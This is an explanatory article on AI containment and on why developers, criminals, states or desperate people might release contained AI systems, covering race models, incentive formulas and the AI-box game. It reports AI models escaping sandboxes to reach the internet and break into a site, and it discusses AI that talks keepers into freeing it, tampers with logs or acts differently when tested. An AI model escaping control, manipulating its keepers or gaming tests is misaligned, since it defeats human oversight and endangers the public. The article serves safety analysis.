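# Why people release AI systems that were meant to be contained: competition, social pressure and the limits of technical containment

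## What containment means, and who can end it

AI containment is the use of technical limits on what an artificial intelligence system can reach or do. A developer can disconnect the system from the internet, run it in a walled-off part of a computer, or restrict its answers to a narrow format. Older texts call much the same practice "boxing" or "confinement". Developers contain a system because they do not fully know how it will behave and want to find out without giving it the means to do damage.

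Much of the writing on containment is about whether a clever enough system could break out. But even when the container works, the people in charge of it may open it themselves, for money, out of fear of a rival or for some other reason. Better engineering does not solve this problem, because the people with a motive to open the container also control the engineering.

### Containment, escape and release

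*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) defines containment for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with broad abilities at or above the human level. Containment means stopping such a system from tampering with its surroundings without authorization, and ensuring that developers can trust what they observe during tests. A system that could edit its own log files, for example, could appear to pass any test. The container described in the paper must therefore protect the logs. Besides cutting the network connection, it must also block accidental channels such as radio interference, include tripwires that halt the system, and let staff restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards.

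Writers use the term "containment" in different ways. The glossary of *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses "confinement" only for measures built into the AI system, and "containment" for both those and measures in the rest of the world. A single company can switch off only the built-in measures by itself.

AI companies today usually contain risky tests in a sandbox, which *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) describes as a confined environment that keeps a model separate from everything else. Companies often remove the model's internal safety guardrails for these tests to measure everything it can do, which leaves the sandbox as the main barrier.

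OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running such a test in July 2026 to measure how well its models could hack. It had left the sandbox very limited network access so that the models could install resources from third-party software hosted inside the company. The models found an unknown flaw in that software, reached the open internet through it, and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. They did all this in pursuit of the test's goal, according to OpenAI's account in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). This was an escape because the system got past its containment without anyone deciding to let it out, although people had decided to leave the limited connection it used.

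Release is a decision by people to loosen or end containment. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI chose to put the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b online for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it.

A system's keeper is whoever has the power to make such a decision. This is usually the developer, but it can also be a customer, a user or a state.

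### Degrees of release

Release is usually gradual. A keeper can loosen containment a little, watch what happens, and then loosen it further or pull back. Some steps are harder to reverse than others.

| Step | What the keeper allows | Can the keeper undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Staff use the system for the company's own work | Yes, but the work it has done stays in use |
| Network access | The system reaches outside computers | Yes, but not what it did while connected |
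| Authority to act | The system acts without a person approving each action | Yes for future actions, often not for past ones |
| Public service | Outsiders use the system while the developer keeps the weights | Yes |
| Open weights | Anyone can download, run and alter the model | No |

Some of these steps concern who may use the system and others concern what the system may do, so they do not form a strict order. A chatbot with millions of users may be unable to change anything outside its chat window. An agent (a system that carries out tasks by using software tools and accounts) may be able to modify a company's servers even if only ten people inside that company use it.

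Internal deployment is a form of release that is easy to overlook because the system stays inside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it as making a system available for use exclusively within the organization that developed it. Unlike a system in testing, an internally deployed system does real work, often with fewer restrictions than the public version has. Companies use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and may let a system read private code or launch the training of other models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will be used inside the companies that build them before anyone else gets them. A company can in principle switch such a system off at any time, but doing so becomes more disruptive as the company relies on it more. Kwon and Casper cite a statement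 by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, that AI was generating roughly 90% of the company's internal code.

Cutting off an AI system's network access is simple, but someone has to do it. In September 2026 another OpenAI system escaped from a training environment that was supposed to have no internet connection and sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that a human reviewer acknowledged the alarm within three minutes, but the training run did not stop automatically, as it should have, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped it by hand. The queries were harmless (one was "What is the capital of France"), but the delay could have mattered if they had not been. OpenAI then paused training with tool use on its most capable models until it could fix the gap.

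Authority to act corresponds to "directness of impact" in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), which is the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a human in between. A keeper can take this authority back, but that does not undo what the system has already done. For example, the American firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 2012 through a glitch in its trading software, and turning the software off did not return the money.

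A public service, also called structured access, lets outsiders use a model while the developer keeps the weights. The developer can watch for misuse, close accounts, change the filters or end the service. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Fatimah reports that in June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos, over concern that hackers could use them to find and exploit software flaws.

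Nothing comparable is possible with open weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare the GPT-4o episode with the publication of gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face. If OpenAI stopped distributing the model, every existing copy would still work. Anyone running the model can also disable external filters, and further training on enough data can remove any safeguard inside it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that if a model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous after publication, the response has to shift from the model to the world around it. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, that might mean tighter control over the sale of reagents.

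The models at stake here are capable. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's tests before release put its open model gpt-oss-120b just 1.2 percentage points behind its leading closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological risk. Other developers' open models did about as well, which weakens the case that this release changed much. It also shows that one developer's restraint would have achieved little by then.

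Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, uses a finer scale with six levels of outside access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's servers, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open with training data and code included. The scale presents the level as the developer's choice, but sometimes someone else decides it. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them 12 days in. As long as the weights exist and people have access to them, a release that the developer could have reversed can become one that nobody can reverse.

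### Why a perfect container is not enough

Even if engineers built a container that no AI system could break out of, people could still open it, and they would have a reason to, because they want something from the system inside. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) describes containment as a tool for testing and developing systems that will have other, more robust safety properties, not as a long-term solution. Containment is therefore meant to end eventually, which leaves open when it should end and who decides.

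In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, the researcher Kaj Sotala points out that confinement assumes the people building an AI are motivated to keep it confined. Even if a cautious group does everything right, its success may be of limited benefit if a different group later builds a similar system and deliberately releases it.

Each additional developer therefore adds a keeper. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough minimum for their number: 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which describe how a developer will manage the risks of more capable models, in 2025. If each of the 12 held a dangerous system and had a 5% chance of releasing it in a given year, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all of them would hold back would be 0.95^12, or about 54%. The chance that at least one would release its system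 would be about 46%, compared with 5% for a single keeper. The 5% is made up, and real companies' decisions are not independent, because they watch one another closely. But the risk still rises with the number of keepers, because the safety of the whole group depends on its least careful member, and adding members does not make that one more careful.

Twelve is also too low. Inside a company, an employee with the right permissions can redirect an internal system or widen its access, by intention or through a badly written instruction. And publishing the weights turns everyone who downloads them into a keeper. (Downloads are not people, so 3 million downloads a month does not mean 3 million new keepers a month. It still means a great many.)

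Most of these keepers hold weaker systems than the leaders do, so at any given moment their carelessness matters less. But Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by 6 to 12 months. If those estimates hold, a leading developer that keeps a dangerous system contained has about that long before someone publishes a comparable one. That delay may help a lot if people use it to prepare.

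### The release condition

When does a keeper gain by opening the container? A simple inequality captures the financial part of the answer. Let G be what the keeper gains from release, compared with keeping the system contained. Let H be the size of the harm that release might cause, p the probability of that harm, and s the share of it that falls on the keeper. The keeper's expected cost is then p × s × H, and the keeper gains by releasing when

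G > p × s × H

Society as a whole bears the entire harm, so its expected harm is p × H. The keeper and society disagree because of s.

In an example with invented numbers, a company expects to earn $2 billion from a release that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The company would bear 5% of that damage.

- The company's expected cost is 1% × 5% × $1 trillion = $0.5 billion.
- Society's expected harm is 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion.

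The company expects a net gain of $1.5 billion, so it releases the system. It would do so at any probability of disaster below 4%, the point at which its expected cost equals its $2 billion gain. To deter release at a probability of 1%, someone would have to raise the company's share of the damage from 5% to 20%.

This does not prove that the release is a mistake, because customers and the public also benefit from AI systems, and G does not include their benefits. If everyone's benefits together came to more than $10 billion, release would be worthwhile for society even at these odds. But the company would make the same decision either way, because its calculation leaves out the public's benefits and most of the public's losses.

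There are good reasons to expect s to be well below 1, perhaps as low as 5%. A major AI disaster would mostly hit people who are neither the company nor its customers, as *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) observes, and the losses could be too large for a company or an insurer to cover. Lawyers call an injurer "judgment-proof" when it has too few assets to compensate its victims, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) stresses that this happens to large firms as well as to individuals. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt a firm, the firm has no financial reason to care how much worse it gets. A firm with $50 billion in assets can lose no more than that, which is 5% of $1 trillion. If the possible damage doubles to $2 trillion, s falls to 2.5%, and society's expected harm rises to $20 billion while the firm's expected cost stays at $0.5 billion.

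Economists who model AI deployment find the same gap using other methods. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats catastrophic risk as an externality, a cost to people outside the transaction that companies ignore in their release decisions while keeping the private gains. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the equivalent of s is a "priced liability wedge", the degree to which unverified risk affects a firm's profits through insurance, law or reputation. When the wedge is small, firms profit most by deploying agents that nobody has checked.

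*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that deploys AI agents which attackers might compromise. Society's problem is the same as the firm's, except that breach losses are given 1 + e times as much weight, where e is the ratio of outsiders' losses to the firm's own. The firm's share of the losses, called s above, is therefore 1/(1 + e), and a share of 5% means that outsiders lose 19 times what the firm does. In the model, a firm may deploy less AI because of possible attacks and still deploy more than is best for society, so a company's visible caution is weak evidence that it is cautious enough.

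Heavier containment raises G, the difference between what a released system earns and what a contained one earns, because it makes the contained system less useful. Babcock and colleagues sort containment into light, medium and heavy by how much it burdens the developer. Light containment is about as much trouble as using a software library. Heavy containment might let the system answer only a few multiple-choice questions, which would stop it from talking its way out but also make it nearly useless. The most secure measures therefore give the system's keeper the most to gain by removing them, and a somewhat weaker container that leaves the system useful may last longer.

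The formula is crude in other ways. A keeper acts on its own estimate of the probability of disaster, which may be wrong. If the true chance in the example were 10%, the company's own expected cost would be $5 billion, and a company that estimated the chance at 1% would release the system at an expected loss. The formula also ignores rivals, whose presence changes the calculation. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe that would ruin both competitors equally does not affect the decision to deploy. Finally, the formula leaves out every motive other than gain. A keeper who thinks that confining the system is wrong might release it even if G were zero.

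## Early containment proposals and the reasons someone might free an AI, 1993–2018

Writers argued about AI containment long before any system needed containing. Most of them assumed that the AI would try to escape and its keeper would try to stop it, and they asked whether a human could succeed against something much more intelligent. Until about 2013, hardly anyone discussed at length why a keeper might want to release the AI.

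### The prisoner and the guard

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) called confining superhuman machines "intrinsically impractical". He was replying to the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could hold such machines behind rules or physical barriers and use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. At that ratio, the prisoner does a year of thinking in about 32 seconds of the captors' time. Vinge had little doubt that, given years to think, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to set him free.

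In Vinge's scenario, the keepers want the machine to stay contained, but they built it to get advice, and they follow advice that they are too slow to check. If they ignored everything it told them, they would have no reason to run it. The machine's speed may help it less than Vinge thought, because it cannot learn about its keepers faster than evidence about them arrives.

Drexler's other option was to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less capable than one without them. He added in a parenthesis that human competition would therefore favor the more dangerous kind. In that scenario, the keepers are no longer trying to contain the machine, but Vinge did not develop the idea.

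Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, turned the argument into a game in 2002. He kept meeting people who were sure that no AI could talk them into releasing it, so he offered to play the AI while they played the gatekeeper. The players talk over a private text channel for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper never releases the AI, the AI player pays a small sum, $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. A release counts only if the gatekeeper really decides on it, which rules out tricks, and the AI player may not offer money or make threats outside the game. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. Afterwards both players reveal only the outcome.

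Yudkowsky played the AI, and the first two gatekeepers both let him out. He wrote to a mailing list at the time that the second had held out for about four hours (Yudkowsky, 2002). He later played three more games for stakes in the thousands of dollars, winning the first and losing the other two.

This is weak evidence, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results anecdotal. Three wins in five games fit any true success rate from about 15% to 95%, and because the conversations are secret, nobody can check what moved the gatekeepers. Both losses came when the gatekeeper had real money at stake, which may mean that people hold out better when giving in costs them something. (The one who gave in at those stakes had gone in meaning to ignore the money.)

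The rules also remove most of the circumstances a real keeper would face. The gatekeeper starts out wanting to hold the AI, has sole authority to release it, and may not consult friends or answer to a committee. No employer would profit from its release, and no rival is about to release something similar. Yudkowsky suggested that other people try variants with committees, or with staff who are able to open the box but not authorized to.

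*The leakproof singularity* (2009) reports a talk in which the philosopher David Chalmers proposed creating AI systems inside simulated worlds, with no input from our world and no hint that an outside exists. People would observe the systems but hide their reactions, because a system that could detect those reactions could learn to manipulate the observers. The plan requires observers patient enough to go slowly and never respond to what they see.

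The proposal also has a flaw, which Chalmers (2010) himself described in *The Singularity*. An AI has to affect people somehow to be useful or even interesting to them, and at the very least they must observe it. Nobody could observe a perfectly sealed AI, because observing it lets information out of its world and changes what happens in ours.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) accepted limited communication with a contained AI. They studied an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. (Bostrom came up with the name, according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*.) *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), lists some of the checks they considered. Operators could mix in questions they already knew the answers to, or ask several different systems the same question and compare the replies. They could also leave something tempting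 where the system was forbidden to go and see whether it went there. Armstrong and his coauthors thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still dangerous. Their checks work only if the operators keep running them and want nothing from the system but answers.

### What isolation costs

Heavier containment makes a system less useful, and each restriction in these proposals takes away something different.

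| Restriction | Danger it reduces | What the keeper gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The system learns nothing about people | Manipulation of the keeper | Any task that requires knowing about people |
| Staff wipe its memory after each job | Plans that stretch over many jobs | Anything it learned on earlier jobs |
| Staff ask only questions that people could answer themselves | Reliance on answers nobody can check | Answers beyond human ability |
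| Nobody observes it | Every kind of leak | Everything |

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed the restriction to questions that people could answer themselves, which he calls "safe questions". A researcher with two possible cancer treatments, for example, might ask the AI which to pursue first. The researcher could have found the better treatment without help, so the AI only speeds up the work. Saving years on a cancer treatment is valuable, but the same researcher will also have questions that no human can answer and the AI could. A keeper who allows only safe questions has to refuse these most valuable answers day after day.

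### From escape to release

Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded in a subsection heading that "Oracles are likely to be released". An AI that acts freely can do more for its owners than one that only answers questions, and turning an oracle into an agent is relatively easy. Many owners will therefore want to do it.

They still wanted cheap, ready-to-use confinement software, so that a team that unexpectedly built a general AI would at least have something to put it in. But they worried that such a team might install the software and then feel it had done its duty.

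Sotala compiled a list of motives for release in 2016. He was answering critics who treat the case for AI risk as a chain of events, so that preventing any one event removes the danger. He replied that an AI could either escape or be deliberately released, so preventing one leaves the other possible. Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) added crime and terrorism to the list. It previewed a longer chapter, which appeared in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024). In that chapter, he calls preventing escape the technical challenge of containment and preventing release the social one.

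### Profit and competition

Sotala argues that a company that puts a capable AI in charge can expect it to think faster than the staff, take in more information and waste no time on office politics. Competitors then have to do the same or fall behind. The release can happen gradually, without one big decision. The company lets an existing system do a little more, or adds a new ability and hands over the jobs that go with it, and each time fewer people remain in the process.

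Finance was an early case of competition discouraging human oversight. Trading algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second, so nobody can approve each trade, and a firm that insisted on approval would lose to firms that did not. Sotala takes Knight Capital's $440 million loss as a sign that some companies will accept large risks when the possible profit is large enough.

The example is weaker than that. We can infer little from a glitch about how much risk Knight's managers thought they were taking. Knight also bore the loss itself, so its share s in the release condition was close to 1, where a firm has the most reason to be careful. Firms that make such mistakes with their own money will probably be no more careful when strangers would bear most of the damage, but Knight's case is not direct evidence of that.

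Sotala expects established companies to hold back, because a malfunction could cost them a lot, and startups to move first. The chapter's extreme version of this draws on the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who has argued that under American law a person can register a limited liability company, sign an agreement that puts an AI in charge of it, and then leave the company. A developer could start many such companies and risk only the money put into each. If a few did well, established competitors would come under pressure to hand control to AIs too.

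Armies have similar reasons to give machines more autonomy. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Wallach and Allen's account of American plans to move the operators of robotic weapons from "in the loop" to "on the loop". An operator in the loop has to give the order before the weapon can fire, while an operator on the loop watches the weapon act by itself and can step in. Some missile defense systems already gave operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan, which may be too little time for a real decision.

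Sotala passes on three explanations from the philosopher Robert Sparrow for why militaries would want autonomous weapons. Remotely piloted drones need a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam and which does not work well for submarines. Air combat is reaching the limits of human reaction time. Drone crews are expensive, and they get bored, which causes accidents. Only the explanation about reaction time depends much on having a fast enemy, and an army with no rival would still save money by removing the crew.

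Competition, however, rewards only the autonomy that is profitable, which stops short of complete freedom. A delivery company, for example, can automate its whole fleet without giving any system access to its bank accounts. Regulators can also reduce the pressure by setting the same limit for every competitor. The strength of the pressure depends on the number of rivals and how far apart they are, and researchers have studied both factors with formal models since 2013.

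### Crime and terrorism

A criminal might release an AI to avoid the blame for what it does, according to Sotala's chapter, which draws on the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki. If someone gives an autonomous agent a general goal, such as making as much profit as possible, and the agent decides by itself to commit a crime, prosecutors may be able to convict that person only of recklessness, not of the crime itself. LoPucki thinks this gap in liability is one reason people will eventually create companies run by AI. Such a company could open bank accounts, rent property and sue people even if its founder were anonymous.

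The arrangement also suits terrorists. People who plan an attack risk their lives and their freedom, while an AI-run company that plans one risks only the money it spends. A criminal who uses the arrangement lowers s in the release condition, but the inequality does not apply to terrorists, because they want the harm. Most terrorist groups want something from the world and would not destroy it, but Sotala mentions religious and environmental extremists who might.

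Profit-seeking criminals have a less convincing motive than terrorists for freeing an AI. They would still have to collect their profit, and an AI beyond anyone's control has no obligation to pay. A sensible thief would keep control of the system and hide the connection, which is harmful but is not release. Terrorists do not need to make money from the AI, but they lack a capable system, so the threat they pose depends largely on whether they can steal or download one.

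### Conviction

Some people may free an AI because they come to believe that it is wrong to keep it locked up. Philosophers such as David Gunkel had raised the question of machine rights by 2012. Sotala adds that a designer might see the AI as something like a child and feel that it deserves to act for itself, even if the designer knew it could not suffer. Others might free it for aesthetic reasons, because they prefer a world where advanced minds are free.

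A larger fine might not stop such people, who may be among the most conscientious on the team. But moral concern for an AI need not lead to release. Someone who thinks the system can suffer could ask for better treatment inside the container, and anyone who takes morality seriously should also care about the people outside it. When Sotala wrote, he could cite philosophers' arguments but no case of anyone freeing an AI on principle. Cases of attachment to AI systems came later, mostly among users.

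### Confidence

A team that believes its system is safe has no reason to contain it. According to Sotala, researchers might believe their system is safe because they think it is not capable enough to be dangerous, or because they think it is capable but shares human values and so would not deliberately cause harm.

When Sotala wrote in 2016, AI researchers used no confinement safeguards, and many systems were connected directly to the internet. He thought this was reasonable because those systems were nowhere near general intelligence. But he worried that whether anyone noticed when that was no longer true would depend on the safety culture of the particular group.

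A good test record is less reassuring than it may seem. A system that misbehaves in 3% of tests will pass 100 tests in a row about one time in twenty. This also assumes that the system behaves the same way outside tests, and a system that can recognize a test might not.

Unlike the other motives, confidence that a system is safe may be justified. A team that released a safe system on good evidence would have done nothing wrong. But a team that is wrong can feel just as sure as one that is right. If several teams are working on similar systems, the first to release may be the one that most underestimates the danger.

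### Desperation

The economist James Miller described how a keeper close to death, from illness or because they are on the losing side of a war, might free an AI that they know to be dangerous. Sotala and Yampolskiy call this rational if the person cares mostly about their own survival and prefers even a small chance of rescue to near-certain death.

Suppose a keeper has a 90% chance of dying if the AI stays contained, and so a 10% chance of living. Let q be the keeper's chance of living after release, counting every way in which the AI might save or kill them. A keeper who cares only about survival gains from release whenever

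q > 10%

This inequality leaves out the risk to everyone else. Suppose an AI has a 15% chance of curing the keeper and an 85% chance of killing everyone on Earth, including the keeper. Releasing it raises the keeper's chance of living from 10% to 15%, but the expected death toll is 85% of 8 billion people, or 6.8 billion.

The keeper has to be astonishingly selfish for this to work. Let w be the value the keeper puts on a stranger's life, as a fraction of their own. Release then pays only if

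0.05 > w × 6.8 billion

which means that w must be below about one in 136 billion. Better odds do not change this much. If the AI had a 50% chance of curing the keeper and only a 1% chance of killing everyone, w would still have to be below one in 200 million. Nearly everyone cares about strangers more than that.

But dying people do not make this calculation, and they have every reason to doubt a warning that would keep them from a cure. That doubt makes their desperation more dangerous. A desperate government is more dangerous still. The leaders of a country that is losing a war can tell themselves that they are acting for millions of their people, and they may control a system that no patient could reach. Miller thought that a country losing the race to general AI might launch a nuclear first strike, although retaliation could kill most of its population. If he is right, the same government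 could well release its unfinished system first, which would be easier.

### Control through advice

An AI can also end up in control without anyone releasing it, if people follow its advice so regularly that it is in effect making the decisions. Sotala gives the example of a system that officially only advises a corporation. Its advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it.

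Concern about people deferring to computers is older than the debate about superhuman AI. Friedman and Kahn warned in 1992 that doctors could come to trust APACHE, a computer system that advised them, so much that they would act on its recommendations automatically and find them hard to challenge. Bostrom and Yudkowsky observed that bureaucrats often follow procedures to the letter to protect themselves from blame, and that following an AI would protect them even better. An official would be blamed more for wrongly overruling the system than for making a mistake by following it, as everybody else does.

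Following the advice can be sensible as well as convenient. A doctor who is right 90% of the time on some yes-or-no question and a system that is right 99% of the time would disagree in 108 of 1,000 cases if their mistakes were independent, and the system would be right in 99 of those. A doctor who always deferred to the system would therefore do much better than one who never did. But the doctor would also accept the 9 mistakes that they had correctly spotted, and would probably stop looking for them after a while. That may be acceptable when the mistakes are random, but it is terrible if the system is accurate for years and then misleads people about the one thing that matters.

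Friedman and Kahn made a prediction about APACHE, but Sotala's chapter also describes cases that had already happened, drawn from the writer Cathy O'Neil. Officials fired teachers whom statistical models rated ineffective and gave longer sentences to offenders whom the models rated likely to reoffend. The models could be trade secrets, which made them hard to criticize. Some of the people involved doubted the results and could even point to a likely error, but they accepted the model's authority unless they could prove it wrong.

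Soldiers may also hand over control to a machine. Wallach and Allen describe robots that locate enemy snipers and point them out. If soldiers trust such a robot and shoot where it points, the robot is already choosing the targets, and arming it would only remove the formality of having a person pull the trigger.

No technical barrier stops this, because the advice goes out through the one channel the keeper deliberately left open. People would probably refuse if the system told them to do something monstrous, but they are much less likely to refuse a long series of reasonable suggestions. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that even a system that only gives advice needs to be safe by design.

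### What a careful developer can rule out

A developer can greatly reduce the risk from motives that affect one employee at a time by requiring two people to approve a release. Suppose ten employees each have a 1% chance in a given year of wanting to release the system, because of a bribe, a change of moral conviction or a fatal illness. If any of them can act alone, the chance that at least one will want to is about 9.6%. If release takes two of them, the chance that at least two will want to in the same year is about 0.4%. Yudkowsky's game has a single gatekeeper, so it leaves out this simple protection. The protection weakens if one employee can convert another, which may well happen among people who work together every day.

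Requiring additional signatures does little about motives that affect everyone at once. When a competitor takes the company's customers, all ten signatories feel the pressure, and so does the chief executive who wrote the rule. If the company is about to go bankrupt, they are all desperate. Confidence may be the hardest motive to deal with, because the whole team has seen the same reassuring tests, so ten signatures provide little more assurance than one. A developer can give outsiders with no stake in the release the power to block it, but must then keep to that arrangement when it becomes expensive. Similarly, staff can be ordered to question the system's advice, but they will do so less and less if the system keeps being right.

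A developer cannot rule out any of these motives in other organizations. It can make theft harder by guarding its weights, and it can publish what it knows about the dangers, but it cannot control how close a rival is to bankruptcy, what a foreign government will do when it is losing a war, or how another team interprets its own test results.

Sam Altman was more hopeful when he helped found OpenAI. An interviewer asked whether giving everyone the technology might empower "Dr. Evil". Altman's reply, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*, compared AI systems to people. He said most people are good and together restrain the few who are not, and he expected many AI systems to restrain the occasional bad one in the same way. That could work against a fraudster or a hacker if the defenders' systems are about as good as the attacker's. It would work much less well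 against someone who used a released system to make a pathogen, because the attacker could use it before the defenders had a vaccine.

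## Models of competition between developers, 2013–2026

The release condition describes a keeper who decides alone, but a developer with rivals also has to consider what they will do if it holds back. That depends on how many rivals there are, how close together they are and how much each minds losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) built these factors into a mathematical model that researchers were still extending and disputing in 2026.

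### A race with one winner

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a number between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu), with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

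The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If a team wins at a safety level of 0.8, there is a 20% chance of disaster. For a developer that already has a contained system, choosing a lower safety level could mean releasing it after two weeks of testing instead of six months.

A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a successful AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

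Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ (delta). If the leader's safety level is L, the follower has two options:

- It can accept defeat. The leader's AI works with probability L, so this is worth L × (1 − e) to the follower.
- It can cut its own safety level to just below L − Δ, which is enough to overtake the leader. This is worth about L − Δ.

Overtaking is better when L − Δ is greater than L × (1 − e), which simplifies to L > Δ/e. As long as the leader is more careful than that, the follower gains by undercutting it, and the leader then gains by cutting its own safety a little to get back in front. The cuts stop when the leader reaches Δ/e. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, they never start. Therefore

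leader's safety level = min(1, Δ/e)

Armstrong and his coauthors reach the same result for any number of teams, with Δ as the leader's margin over the second-placed team. With a lead of 0.3, it gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |

The leader is just as capable in the last row as in the first. It takes more risk because the follower hates losing more and would therefore risk more to win. At an enmity of 0.6, the follower's safety level is 0.2. The follower still loses, so its own recklessness never causes a disaster, but it pushes the leader's safety level down to 0.5.

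Enmity between states could be close to 1. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that reasoning like that behind the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know less. In one case each team knows only its own capability, and in another it does not even know that. The second case is less strange than it sounds, because a team can know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. With μ = 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

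| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams are safest when they know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows a rival is just behind it has a strong reason to cut corners, while a team that knows nothing can only guess whether cutting safety slightly would change the result. Teams that know only their own capabilities can be safer than teams that also know their rivals', but the reverse is true when enmity is low and capability matters little.

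Adding teams increases the danger in the first and last rows whatever the other numbers are. In the middle row, where each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%.

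Real developers are closest to the last row, because they publish test scores with most of their models and outsiders rank the results. Keeping capabilities secret would make them safer in the model, but Armstrong and his coauthors point out that it would also make it harder for teams to trust each other. They see more promise in reducing enmity through shared technology, common aims or joint projects. Merging two teams has the added benefit of reducing the number of competitors.

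### The unilateralist's curse

Having many keepers is dangerous even if none of them is selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for the world and can each act alone. Each member estimates the value of some action, such as releasing an AI system, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors, so a harmful action happens if the most optimistic member mistakenly estimates its value as positive, even if everyone else judges it correctly.

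If each of N members has an independent probability p of making that mistake, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten keepers each have a 5% chance of releasing the system, the chance that at least one does is about 40%, by the same calculation that gave 46% for the twelve companies in the first section. Nobody in the group has to be especially careless. If release is harmful by one standard deviation of the members' errors in estimating its value, each member has a 16% chance of thinking it beneficial, and with four members, release is about as likely as not.

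In 1859 the wealthy grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits from England and released them in Australia. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm and would provide some hunting. Many other people could have done the same and had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland, and Austin could not have undone the release. Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. The unilateralist's curse is milder for releases that a developer can reverse.

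Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone. One way is for each to assume that they are the most optimistic member of the group, since their decision makes a difference only if everyone else has held back. In their example, each member of a group of two should act only if they estimate the benefit at more than 0.54 standard deviations, and in a group of four the threshold rises to one standard deviation. Another way is to defer to a vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. They agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February.

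Giving every keeper a veto produces the opposite bias, because the most pessimistic keeper then decides and the group rejects some releases that would have been good. This is probably the better mistake for a system that could cause a catastrophe, but a company that applied the rule to every product would lose a lot of business to rivals that did not.

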